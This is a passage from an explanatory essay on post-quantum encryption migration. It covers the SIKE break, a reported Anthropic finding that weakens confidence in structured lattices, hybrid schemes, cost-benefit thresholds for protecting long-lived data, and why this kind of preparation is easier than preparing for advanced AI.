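A stronger reason to wait is that the replacements could fail. SIKE was a candidate for NIST's standards until two researchers at KU Leuven broke it in 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. An organisation that had already replaced its encryption with SIKE would have been vulnerable immediately, rather than only once quantum computers could break its old encryption.

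On 30 November 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. At the sizes used in practice, the new attack would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Still, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

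The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, examined the work and advised organisations to continue replacing their encryption. They argue that anyone who delays keeps using older encryption that a far smaller quantum computer could break. This is a good reply to people who would wait because of the lattice result, but it doesn't address the worry about another SIKE, which an ordinary computer was able to break.

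An organisation can guard against that risk with a *hybrid*, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a quantum computer breaks the old method while the data still matters, and a 3% chance that an ordinary computer breaks the new one (both figures are invented). If the two events are independent, the hybrid has about a 1% chance of failing. Hybrids need more computing power, and the Office of Management and Budget regards them as a complicated stopgap.

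An RSA hybrid wouldn't help against a better version of Anthropic's attack, since a large enough quantum computer would break both halves. The review group therefore recommends combining new methods that rest on different kinds of mathematics. It also advises organisations to build systems that let them quickly replace a method if it fails. If they do, an early mistake is easier to correct, so there is less to gain by waiting for more certainty.

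The sceptics' doubts about the date matter less for the most sensitive data. If exposing a year of an agency's traffic would do ten times as much harm as protecting it costs, protection is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is above 10%. Halving even the survey's lowest ten-year figure leaves 14%, which is enough to justify protecting data now if it must stay secret for ten years. If exposure would do only twice as much harm as protection costs, the threshold is 50%, and a sceptic would reasonably wait for the next hardware upgrade.

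### Why this is easier than preparing for advanced AI

Experts disagree about when quantum computers will break RSA-2048, but they agree on what would count as breaking it. They can also set intermediate tests. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposes a smaller code-breaking problem that would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes to solve, and solving it would be a clear warning. In contrast, forecasters of AGI are often predicting different events, as the surveys discussed earlier show.

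The remedy also exists already. An agency can buy products that use the new standards, install them and check that they work, whereas a foundation that funds AI safety research doesn't know whether it will produce a solution. Unless someone finds a flaw, the new encryption will be worth about as much in thirty years as in ten, while much AI research loses value as the systems change.

The work is also easier to divide. An agency can protect its most sensitive database this year and the rest later, and each step reduces the harm even if the agency never finishes. Organisations still depend on their suppliers and partners, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, but they don't need every government to cooperate.

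A government that builds the first code-breaking quantum computer has good reason to keep it secret, since its targets would hurry to change their encryption if they knew. A plan that waits for news of the machine before protecting long-lived data could therefore start years after the machine arrives, as well as years after adversaries began recording encrypted data.
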